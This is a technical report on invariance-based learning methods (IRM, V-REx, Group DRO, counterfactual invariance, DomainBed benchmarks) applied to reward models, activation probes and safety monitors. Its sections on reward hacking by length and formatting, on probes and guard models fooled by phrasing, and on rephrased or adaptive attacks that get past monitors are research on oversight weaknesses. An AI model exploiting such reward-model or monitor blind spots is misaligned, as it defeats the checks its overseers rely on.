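# Lessons from invariance-based learning for reward models, probes and monitors

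## Background: learning from several environments, and the scores used in alignment

Invariance-based learning is a family of machine-learning methods for data that come from several settings. The methods train a model on all the settings together and are designed to make it keep only the patterns that hold in every one, on the reasoning that these patterns will probably hold in a new setting too. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known version, IRM. In later comparisons, IRM and its relatives often did no better than ordinary training.

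AI alignment researchers face a similar problem when they build models that score text. They want the score to depend on what the text says or does, not on its length, tone or formatting. Invariance training looks like a natural tool for this. How much its poor record should count against it depends on why it failed and whether the same causes are present when the model must ignore a writing style instead of a green field.

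### Cows, camels and plain training

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), or plain training. The developer pools all the labelled examples, ignoring where each one came from, and adjusts the model until its average error on the pool is as low as possible.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can reduce its training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

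The cow on the beach example comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They showed that a commercial image tagger recognised cows in alpine pastures but, by the sea, either missed them or labelled them only "mammal". They then measured the effect using camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed in one place. A classifier trained on photographs of animals at ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine others, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double. The scenery behind the animal therefore can't fully explain the gap; lighting and camera angle also change from place to place.

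The data from each camera location form an environment, or domain, which is one of several datasets for the same task collected under different conditions. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes across environments, as with pasture in images of cows. Domain generalization means learning from several environments to predict well in one never seen in training. *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from domain adaptation, where the developer may use some unlabelled examples from the test environment.

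R_e(f) is the average loss of a predictor f in environment e. Plain training minimises the average of R_e(f) over the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues have the harder goal of a small maximum of R_e(f) over all environments that could arise, including those nobody has sampled.

A small regression problem from their paper shows how far apart the two goals can be. A variable X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

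Y = X1 + noise of variance σ², X2 = Y + noise of variance 1.

The best least-squares prediction of Y from both variables puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on X1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X2. With σ² at 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, X2 gets a weight of 0.91 or 0.95, because it tracks Y with less noise than X1 does. If something outside the system sets X2 to a million in a new environment, the prediction misses by more than 900,000. Only the rule that puts weight 1 on X1 and 0 on X2 keeps its error bounded in every environment, and nothing in plain training favors that rule.

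Variation between environments might point to the right rule. If cows stand in pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong but differs between countries, whereas cows have the same shape in both. Pooling the pictures discards this information. IRM is meant to use it, by searching for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

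### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on Colored MNIST, an artificial task that later researchers have often reused. They took MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale handwritten digits, and gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped a random 25% of these labels, so a predictor that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. Finally, they coloured each image according to its final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but reversed the colour in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

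Colour is therefore the better predictor in training, and at test time it points the wrong way. The 2019 results, in per cent correct, were these:

| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Plain training on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ceiling for a colour-blind predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

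Plain training worked as intended here. A rule that used only colour would be right 85% of the time across the two training environments, and the pooled data gives no reason to reject it. The network's training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than that, so it must also have memorised some of the noise. At test time the colour rule would be right 10% of the time, and the network's 17.1% is not much better.

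IRM lost about 17 points in training and gained about 50 in the test, which explains the interest in the method. But the IRM model still did four points worse in the test environment than in training, while the grayscale model did only half a point worse, so colour still had some influence on the IRM model's answers. This remaining influence is the residual weight of a spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed that their model was only approximately invariant and suspected that small samples were the cause.

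The best result in the table came from deleting the colour. An experimenter who knows the spurious feature and can remove it without changing anything else does not need IRM, which is meant for cases where nobody can do that.

### Reward models, probes and monitors

This report discusses three kinds of score. For each, "presentation" means the aspects of an input that the score should ignore, such as length, format, tone or wording. "Substance" means the aspects it should track, such as correctness, harm or deception.

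A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train another model, the policy, which learns to write responses that score highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT work, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made one by removing the last layer of a language model and training it to output a single number for a prompt and a response. The training data are pairs: for a prompt x, a person or an AI has preferred a response y_c (chosen) to a response y_r (rejected). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, on which the probability of that preference depends only on the difference between the two scores:

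P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss for the pair is −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). If the chosen response leads by two points, the model gives the observed preference a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Adding a constant to every score does not change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which makes it a case of plain training.

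A reward model can also learn shortcuts. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the label records which response won but not which quality decided the choice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones, so a model can lower its loss by rewarding length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found an older reward model doing this on school mathematics problems. When correct and incorrect solutions were both of normal length (171 and 184 words on average), the reward model chose between them no better than chance. When a language model padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, the reward model preferred them at a high rate. Length is the best-documented of these shortcuts, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*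 (2026) also measures the effect of paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold type.

Unlike the colour of a digit in Colored MNIST, which had no influence on the label, the length of a response may be one of the causes of its label. The annotator reads the response before choosing, and may well have chosen it because it was long. Length may have this influence in every batch of data anyone collects.

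A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes on the way to its output. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes how to train one by picking a layer, recording the activation vector x for a few hundred labelled inputs, and fitting weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b separates, say, harmful requests from safe ones. This is also plain training, but on activations instead of pixels.

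Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that some of these probes relied heavily on how an instruction was phrased. The probes told malicious prompts from ordinary ones with over 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Each original and its rewrite form a matched pair, two versions of one item that differ only in substance (or, in other experiments, only in presentation). The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions correctly. In a follow-up on two of the datasets, GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts, and accuracy rose to 83% or more.

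This is partly because malicious and ordinary prompts looked quite different in the training data. Tsatsos trained probes on a set where alarming words occur in both classes ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). On that set, the probes clearly beat a classifier that saw only the text. But they still flagged 29% to 42% of a new set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

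A monitor is a system that watches a model's inputs, outputs or activations and flags those of concern. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) mentions several kinds: a second language model that reads the conversation, a monitor of the model's written reasoning, and classifiers that run on activations. A probe can thus serve as a monitor, and it adds very little computation because the watched model already computes the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed such probes against misuse of Gemini models. In the paper's tests, a probe that passed only its uncertain cases to a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*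 (2026) describes the same arrangement.

Monitors that read text also rely on shortcuts. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied guard models, which classify chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, below the usual safety threshold of 0.5. Both responses are refusals, so the word "unsafe" may have been enough to lower the second score.

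### The argument for invariance training, in six premises

The proposal is to treat length or phrasing as Arjovsky and colleagues treated colour. This means gathering data from environments in which presentation correlates with the label to different degrees, and training the score to rely only on features whose relationship to the label stays the same. The case for this rests on the following assumptions, although it can help even if some are not exactly true.

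1. The training objective names the right kind of invariance.
2. Developers can recognise success from the data they have.
3. The training environments vary enough to expose the spurious features.
4. The penalty that developers compute in practice enforces the invariance that the objective names.
5. Presentation can be separated from substance.
6. Use of the score does not push inputs far outside what the model was trained on.

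If all six hold, the score should ignore presentation when it is put to work.

The first premise matters because "invariant" has several conflicting meanings. Some older methods require a model's features to have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues object with a case where half the examples are positive in one environment and 90% are positive in another. If a classifier must give positive answers at the same rate in both environments and is perfectly accurate in the first, it will get at least 40% of the second wrong.

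Colored MNIST shows why model selection, the choice of settings and of when to stop training, is hard. Someone who compared the two models on data from the training environments would see 87.4% accuracy for the one that relies on colour and 70.8% for the other, and would keep the first. Model selection needs validation data that resemble the test data. Beery and colleagues set aside one extra camera location for this, which is possible when there are twenty to choose from.

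On the third, Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random subsets of one large dataset are useless as environments because both follow the same distribution. If colour had disagreed with the label in 15% of cases in both training environments, it would have looked perfectly stable and more predictive than shape.

The fourth premise is that IRM in practice only approximates the ideal objective. That objective is a constrained problem too hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with an invariance penalty, a term added to the loss that grows as the model behaves more differently across environments. They left open whether some predictors that are not invariant could avoid the penalty. In a note on the paper's web page, last edited in 2022, they wrote that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", though they thought it too early to give up.

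The fifth premise holds for digits because colour and shape are separate by construction. The separation is less clear in text. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" differs from "The answer is 12" in tone, but the hedge also gives the reader some indication of how far to trust the answer. A response may be long because it is padded or because the question needed a long answer.

The sixth has no counterpart in the cow example, where the images are not chosen to fool the classifier. Training a policy against a reward model, however, favours whatever the reward model overrates. The result is reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect score leads to poor performance on what the score was meant to measure. Monitors face a similar pressure from users who rephrase a request until it passes, and the improved probes that Kramár and colleagues built did not significantly reduce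 the success of attacks that adapt to them.

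## Four meanings of invariance and the training objectives built on them

The first premise of the argument for invariance training is that the training objective specifies the right kind of invariance. Researchers have used "invariance" for at least four conditions, and a feature can meet one but not another. Φ(X) denotes the features a model computes from an input X, Y denotes the label, and a subscript e denotes the environment.

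- Marginal matching means that the features have the same distribution in every environment: P_e(Φ(X)) does not depend on e.
- Class-conditional matching means that the features have the same distribution within each class: P_e(Φ(X) | Y = y) does not depend on e, for any label y.
- A stable expected label means that inputs with the same features have the same label on average, wherever they come from: E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] does not depend on e.
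- Counterfactual invariance means that an item keeps its score when someone changes only its presentation: f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for any two presentations s and s′.

Counterfactual invariance compares two versions of a single item. The other conditions compare whole populations, and one can easily hold while another fails. Suppose an alarming word occurs in 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones in each of two environments, but half the requests are harmful in the first environment and only a tenth in the second. Class-conditional matching holds. Marginal matching fails, because the word occurs in 50% of requests in the first environment and 18% in the second. The expected label given the word also changes, because a request with the word is harmful 90% of the time in the first environment and 50% of the time in the second, even though people phrase harmful requests the same way in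 both.

### Matching feature distributions

The older methods add to the training loss a distance between the feature distributions of different environments. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write the common form for domain adaptation, with a labelled source environment s and an unlabelled target t:

minimise R_s(f∘Φ) + α · d(P_s(Φ(X)), P_t(Φ(X))).

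Here f is a classifier on the features, α sets the strength of the penalty, and d is the distance. In domain generalization, the same penalty compares the training environments with one another.

The methods differ mainly in d. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict an input's environment from its features, while the main network is trained to produce features that make the discriminator fail. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) finds the function in a large family of smooth functions whose average differs most between the two sets of features. With the usual families, that difference is zero only if the distributions are identical. Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares only the covariance matrices of the features, and matching those is a weaker requirement.

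All of these have a problem when the share of positive labels differs between environments, as in the earlier example with rates of 50% and 90%. If the features are perfectly matched, any classifier that uses them predicts "positive" at the same rate q in both environments. If the true rates are p_s and p_t, its error rate is at least |q − p_s| in the source and |q − p_t| in the target. The two error rates add up to at least |p_s − p_t|, or 40 percentage points in that example, so a lower error in the source means a higher minimum error in the target.

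Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a version that also covers imperfect matching. Let ε_s and ε_t be the two error rates and d_JS the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that runs from 0 to 1. If the labels differ between environments at least as much as the features do, then

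ε_s + ε_t ≥ ½ · [d_JS(P_s(Y), P_t(Y)) − d_JS(P_s(Φ), P_t(Φ))]².

The bound is loose. For rates of 50% and 90% and perfectly matched features, it guarantees only about 7 points of error, while the simple argument gives 40. But the bound applies to any algorithm that matches features, and it shows that better matching raises the minimum error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that such algorithms are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

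That is a little too strong as a practical verdict. Johansson and colleagues trained DANN with MNIST digits as both source and target, and removed one digit class after another from the target. Everything in the target still occurred in the source, so plain training on the source should have been enough. DANN got steadily worse as the label rates in the source and target moved apart. In a second series, they placed the target digits on colour photographs, so they looked quite different from the source digits. DANN helped when the label rates were close, but ended up no better than plain training when they were far apart. They also refitted only the final classifier, using target labels, and it did almost as well as a model trained on the target from the start. So the features still contained the information needed to tell the digits apart, but the classifier fitted on the source no longer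 suited them.

Zhao and colleagues ran DANN between three digit datasets with different label distributions. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept rising. The datasets differ in much besides their label distributions, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with the removed digits.

Matching can fail even when label rates are equal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½, while target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. Half the inputs are positive in each environment, and one rule (positive between −½ and 1½) labels them all correctly. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly, but the positives are now in the upper half for the source and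 the lower half for the target. Any classifier on the shifted inputs is wrong about each point in exactly one environment, so its two error rates sum to 100%.

Class-conditional matching would have ruled out that shift, since the positives land in different places. It also allows label rates to differ, as the alarming-word example shows, but it doesn't make those differences harmless. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss in a new environment by the sum of three terms: the loss in the training environments, the change in each class's frequency multiplied by the training loss on that class, and a term for how far the features have moved within each class. Class-conditional matching reduces only the third term. The frequency term is small if the model is already accurate on every class.

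The condition can also be too strict. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that it fails on Colored MNIST if the mix of digits differs between environments. If class 1 is mostly fives in one environment and mostly nines in another, it looks different in each, although the right label for any digit is the same. A penalty that forces class 1 to look the same in both will remove some of the shape information the classifier needs. A probe for harmful requests would have the same problem if one dataset were mostly about weapons and another mostly about fraud.

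### A stable expected label: from IRM to IRMv1

IRM leaves the distribution of the features free and constrains what they predict. Arjovsky and colleagues say that features Φ elicit an invariant predictor if a single classifier w on top of them is optimal in every environment at once. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the expected label given the features, so this amounts to a stable expected label. The ideal objective is

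minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for each training environment e.

This is a two-level problem because checking the constraint for each candidate Φ requires a separate optimisation in every environment. Doing that at every step of training a neural network is infeasible. The practical version, IRMv1, comes from a series of simplifications.

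Arjovsky and colleagues first turn the constraint into a penalty, λ times some measure of how far w is from optimal in each environment. For a linear classifier w, the obvious measure is its distance from the best linear classifier for that environment. This measure works badly on the regression problem from the background, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. Suppose the features are X1 and c·X2, so that c controls how much of the spurious variable gets through. The right answer is c = 0. But as c shrinks towards zero, the best weight on c·X2 grows without limit to compensate. The penalty is therefore zero at c = 0 but enormous just beside it, and it falls as c grows, so gradient descent would move away from c = 0.

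They replace this distance with the amount by which w violates the equations that a least-squares solution must satisfy:

‖E_e[ΦΦᵀ]w − E_e[ΦY]‖².

This also equals zero exactly when w is optimal, but it varies smoothly. In the example, when w puts weight 1 on X1 and 0 on the other feature, it equals c²σ⁴, which falls gradually to zero as c approaches 0.

A loophole remains. Shrinking the features by some factor and enlarging w by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged and drives the penalty towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w. They prove that in the linear case w can be the single number 1, so that Φ becomes the whole predictor. For squared error the penalty is then, up to a constant, the square of a derivative, and the same derivative exists for other losses. The result is IRMv1:

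minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ( d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ].

The penalty measures how much each environment's loss would change if we scaled all the model's outputs slightly up or down. At an optimum common to all environments, no such rescaling reduces the loss in any of them.

The regression example shows the penalty at work. X1 has the same variance σ² as the noise in Y, again 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Least squares gives these coefficients:

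| Y regressed on | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| X2 alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the causal variable keeps its coefficient. For a predictor a·X1 + b·X2, the derivative inside the IRMv1 penalty works out as

2 · [σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²].

This is zero at both values of σ² only if the part that multiplies σ² and the part that doesn't are both zero. So b = 0, and a is either 0 or 1. The penalty therefore leaves two candidates, always predicting zero and using X1 with its correct weight. Minimising the ordinary loss then selects the second.

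Plain training on equal amounts of data from both environments settles on a = 0.0625 and b = 0.9375. There the derivative is +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, so scaling the predictions down would reduce the loss in the first and scaling them up would reduce it in the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, so plain training stays at this solution. The invariant predictor, which uses X1 alone, has a much higher loss, totaling 30 over the two environments compared with 1.9 for the plain solution. λ therefore has to exceed about 41 before X1 alone has the lower penalized loss. On harder problems, some predictors that are not invariant incur no penalty at all, as a later section explains.

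Invariant causal prediction (ICP), an older statistical method, uses a stricter criterion. It searches for a subset of the variables for which the regression errors have the same distribution in every environment. In the example, it rejects X1 because the errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues add that the search grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that it requires individually meaningful variables, which pixels are not.

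None of this guarantees that an invariant predictor is the best one for unseen environments. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives a condition under which it is, using a stricter definition of invariance than IRM's: the whole distribution of Y given the features must stay the same across environments. The condition is that every possible environment has a possible counterpart in which the invariant features contain all the information about the label that the input has. The paper's example is a dog photographed on grass. Someone could photograph the same dog under the same light in front of a green screen, where the background gives no hint of the label, so a predictor that uses only the animal has the best worst-case performance. If every animal the system will ever see stands in its natural habitat,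 the condition fails, and ignoring the background throws away useful evidence.

### Equal losses, and the smallest worst loss

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, V-REx, on the variance of the losses across the training environments:

minimise Σ_e R_e(f) + β · Var_e(R_e(f)).

In Colored MNIST, a rule that uses only colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a perfect shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in both. With a large enough β, the shape rule does better on the training objective.

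The penalty can also push training towards the wrong feature. In the regression example, the loss of a·X1 + b·X2 is σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b², which is the same for both values of σ² only if a = 0 and b = 1. A strong V-REx penalty would therefore lead to predicting Y from X2 alone, with a loss of 1 in each environment, and reject X1, whose losses are 10 and 20. The paper acknowledges that this happens because V-REx cannot distinguish a badly fitting model from a noisy environment, and that IRM has the advantage where noise levels differ. Preference datasets with different levels of annotator agreement would be an example. However, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx clearly beat IRM on tasks where the mix of inputs changes along with the spurious feature, since IRM has no term that responds to that mix.

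In the comparison of the two running examples below, "met" means that a model could use the feature and still satisfy the condition.

| Condition | Colour | Shape | X1 (cause) | X2 (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal matching | met | met | not met | not met |
| Class-conditional matching | not met | met | not met | met |
| Stable expected label (IRM) | not met | met | met | not met |
| Equal losses (V-REx) | not met | met | not met | met |

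Marginal matching does not exclude colour, because about half the digits are red in every environment. Class-conditional matching keeps X2 because, for a given Y, X2 is always Y plus the same small noise. IRM's condition is the only one that gives the intended answer in both cases, but this is weaker evidence for IRM than it seems, because Arjovsky and colleagues, who proposed IRM, also designed both cases.

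Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) often appears in the same comparisons, but it is not an invariance method. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define it as minimising the largest loss over a set of known groups:

minimise max_g R_g(f).

Minimizing the worst group loss protects against any new mixture of those groups, since the loss on a mixture is an average of the group losses and cannot exceed the worst of them. The objective doesn't require the model to behave the same way across groups, so the model can rely on a spurious feature as long as doing so lowers the worst loss.

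How much this matters depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the colour rule has a worst error rate of 20% and the shape rule 25%, so Group DRO selects the colour rule. In the regression example, the noisier environment always has the larger loss, so Group DRO effectively fits that environment alone and puts a weight of 0.952 on X2, slightly more than plain training does. But Sagawa and colleagues define one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. With Colored MNIST grouped this way, the colour rule misclassifies every image in two of the four groups, while the shape rule misclassifies a quarter of the images in each, so Group DRO selects the shape rule. This grouping requires someone to know the spurious attribute and record it for every training example. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source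 Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the method as useful when spurious correlations come from changing group proportions.

Even then, a large network may fit the training data so well that all the group losses are close to zero and the objective has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on two image datasets. One had photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The other had celebrity faces, where the task was to predict hair colour and the spurious attribute was gender. On the faces, plain training and Group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group with ordinary settings. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights, Group DRO reached 86.7% and plain training 37.8%. On the birds, Group DRO reached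 84.6% under the strong penalty and plain training 21.3%.

Risk extrapolation started as an attempt to go beyond mixtures of training environments by allowing negative weights. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule's errors in the two training environments are 20% and 10%. Weighting them by 8 and −7 gives 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, which is the rule's error in the test environment. The same weights give 25% for the shape rule. The variance penalty is a simpler way to get a similar effect.

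### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of causation

Counterfactual invariance is the most direct statement of the goal for a score that should ignore presentation. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) developed it for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Their method doesn't need separate environments, but it does need data that records the presentation S or a stand-in for it. The difficulty is that nobody observes the counterfactual version of an item. For example, a dataset contains the review an author wrote, but not the one they would have written in a worse mood.

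Veitch and colleagues therefore asked what counterfactual invariance implies about data that one can observe. The answer depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text:

- If the label causes the text, a counterfactually invariant score is independent of S among items with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, and label and presentation may share a common cause but did not influence which items entered the dataset, the score is independent of S overall.
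- If the text causes the label, selection into the dataset produced the association, there is no common cause, and S has no bearing on the label beyond that, the score is again independent of S among items with the same label.

A film critic's star rating is a label that causes the text, because the critic writes the review to express an opinion already formed. With votes on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Suppose that book reviews tend to be cheerful and to get many helpful votes. Product type is then a common cause of sentiment and votes. Across all reviews, the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect are statistically independent of sentiment. Among reviews with many helpful votes, they are not, because a poorly argued review in that set probably had something else in its favour, such as being about a book, and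 is therefore more likely to be cheerful. Conditioning on the label creates this dependence, so it would be a mistake to train with a penalty that forbids it.

The corresponding penalties use MMD to compare the distributions of scores between two presentations. The marginal penalty compares them across all items, and the conditional penalty compares them separately within each label. In general, a model cannot satisfy both. Each is also only a necessary condition for invariance, because the distributions can match even when the scores of individual items change.

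Veitch and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews. In one test, where the label causes the text, they attached a marker to the words "the" and "a" so that these carried a spurious signal, then switched the marker and counted changed predictions. The conditional penalty reduced the changes to 1.4%. The marginal penalty reduced them to 2.8% at best, and its low sensitivity came with very low accuracy. In another test, the model had to predict whether a product was clothing, again a label that affects the text, while ignoring sentiment. The researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives and found that a model trained with the marginal penalty was more sensitive to the swap than one trained with no penalty, so enforcing the wrong condition can be worse than enforcing none.

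Whether the text or the label comes first varies across the scores in this report. A preference label comes after the text. When people write harmful and harmless prompts to order, the label comes first, as in the sentence-pair dataset MNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. Veitch and colleagues found that only the conditional penalty helped on MNLI. Preference data can also fall outside all three cases. If length really influences annotators, and the dataset's builders also filter items by a rule that involves both length and label, the theorem provides no test.

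The theorem also assumes that the part of the text that presentation does not affect is statistically independent of presentation. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as their main limitation and say that where it fails, the penalty discards more information than it should. A small example shows that the penalty can do worse than that. Let Z be the substance of a response, say its correctness, and S its presentation, say its length. Z and S are jointly Gaussian, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Neither affects the other, but some common cause, perhaps the writer's skill, gives them a correlation of 0.6.

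The ideal score is Z. It is counterfactually invariant, because padding a response changes S and leaves Z where it was. Yet it has a correlation of 0.6 with S, so the marginal penalty treats it as biased. Among scores of the form Z + k·S, the covariance with S is 0.6 + k, and forcing this to zero gives

Z − 0.6S.

This score's variance and its covariance with Z are both 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so its correlation with substance is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, down from 1. Training for independence has also made a previously unbiased score penalise length. If someone lengthens a response by one standard deviation without changing its correctness, the score falls by 0.6. The same procedure leaves a correlation with substance of 0.95 when the correlation between Z and S is 0.3, and 0.44 when it is 0.9. No other form of score would solve this, because in this Gaussian case only a constant is both counterfactually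 invariant and independent of S.

The conditional penalty does less damage here. If the label records substance exactly, Z does not vary among items with the same label, so a score equal to Z incurs no penalty. If the label is Z plus noise of variance 1, removing the remaining correlation with S within each label gives a score of roughly Z − 0.37S. This score has a correlation of 0.94 with substance but is still lower for the longer of two equally correct responses.

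## How invariance methods compared with plain training

By 2020, most of these objectives had beaten plain training in the experiments published with them. But the experiments used different datasets, networks and tuning methods, and some papers omitted how the settings were chosen, so readers could not tell how much of a gain came from the objective itself. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reran the main methods under identical conditions, and almost all of the advantage disappeared.

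### DomainBed

The DomainBed test suite has seven image datasets. Two of them, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are artificial. Rotated MNIST shows digits at six angles. PACS shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home and DomainNet also vary the style of picture, with 65 and 345 kinds of object respectively. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita uses images from four camera-trap locations in the work of Beery and colleagues.

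For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one, then repeated this for every other environment. They tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty) for each of the nine algorithms in the first version. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Plain training got the same tuning as the other methods. On the five datasets not made from MNIST, every method also started from the same network, a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

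Someone then has to pick one of the 20 settings. DomainBed compares three ways of doing this:

- Training-environment validation keeps the network that is most accurate on held-back examples from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out validation hides each training environment in turn, trains on the rest, and keeps the settings with the best average accuracy on the hidden ones. A final network then trains on all of them.
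- Test-environment validation keeps the network that is most accurate on labelled examples from the test environment. A developer facing a truly new environment has no such examples, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an "oracle" and don't accept it as a valid way to compare methods.

The average accuracies over the seven datasets, in per cent, were these:

| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-out validation | Test-environment validation |
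|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

In the first column, no method beats plain training by more than 0.2 points, and IRM is a point behind. Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% against 41.2% for plain training. On each of the other six datasets, it scored within 1.3 points of plain training. Group DRO used whole environments as its groups here, not combinations of label and shortcut.

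The conference version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 trained networks. Again, no method improved on the average of plain training by more than one point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. They also compared their plain training with the best published result on each of four datasets. Plain training averaged 81.9%, compared with 81.6% for the published results, although on PACS it reached only 85.5% and another method had reported 87.8%. Some of the earlier papers had used a smaller network, ResNet-18, so part of plain training's advantage comes from using a larger one. This is also a reason to distrust the older comparisons, since a specialised method can easily look better than a weak baseline.

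### The good model that nobody could pick

Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset with a shortcut that is known to reverse. In the table, "reversed" refers to the environment where colour points to the wrong label 90% of the time, and "average" also includes the runs in which one of the other two environments was held out.

| Validation data | Plain training, average | IRM, average | Plain training, reversed | IRM, reversed |
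|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Leave one out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

The averages combine very different results, depending on whether the reversed environment is in the training data. When it is, colour agrees with the label for 80% or 90% of examples in one training environment and 10% in the other. Colour therefore matches the label about half the time in the pooled data and barely helps predict it, so plain training reaches about 73% accuracy, close to the 75% ceiling. The shortcut only hurts accuracy when the reversed environment is the hidden one. In that case, both methods scored about 10%, the same as the colour rule.

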